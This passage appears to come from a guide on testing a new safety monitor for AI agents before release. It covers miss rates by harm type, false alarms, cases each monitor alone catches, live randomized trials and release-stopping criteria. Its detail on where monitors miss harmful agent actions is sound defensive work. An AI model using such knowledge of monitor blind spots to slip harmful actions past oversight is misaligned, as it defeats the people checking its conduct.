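Before release, the developer should report these quantities, each with a 95% interval:

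- The miss rate for each type of harm, with real and synthetic cases kept separate.
- The false alarm rate in ordinary traffic, and the number of escalations per day it would cause.
- The number of harmful actions that only the new monitor catches, and the number that only the old one catches.
- The estimated number of harmful actions that both monitors allow, with the best and worst cases.
- The catch rate and false denial rate of the people who labeled the tests.

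Reporting both the harmful actions that only the new monitor catches and those that only the old one catches keeps a small net gain from looking more certain than it is. Suppose the new monitor catches 14 that the old one missed, and misses six that the old one caught. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

If these results are good, the developer can randomly assign a small share of live sessions to the new monitor. This shows how agents respond when the new monitor blocks them, which can't be learned from stored actions. But it is a slow way to detect a difference in rare damage. If serious damage occurs in one session in 1,000 with the old monitor and one in 2,000 with the new one, the trial needs about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

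The developer may not need to repeat the trial for every update. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from an earlier randomized trial can be used to estimate or bound the effect of a model that was not in it. If an updated monitor decides nearly every case as a tested one did, the bounds on its effect should be narrow. If the agent changed too, the earlier trial would be less reliable evidence of the updated monitor's effect.

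The developer should set the limits for release before seeing any results. Any of these findings should stop it:

- The labelers miss many of the seeded harmful items, which makes the other results unreliable.
- The upper end of the interval for a severe type of harm is above the limit. With a limit of 20%, auto mode's result of 17% on 52 cases would fail, because the interval reaches 30%.
- The new monitor often misses a type of harm that the old one caught, even if it catches more harm overall.
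- The new monitor would allow a type of action that the old one escalated, and nobody has carefully labeled a sample of that type.
- The old monitor is better under some plausible values of the missing labels, and the new one under others.
- The new monitor would escalate more actions than reviewers can examine carefully.

If the only problem is that the new monitor misses harm the old one caught, the developer can run both and send reviewers every action that either one flags. Reviewers would then see more actions, so the developer should measure their catch rate again at the higher workload.
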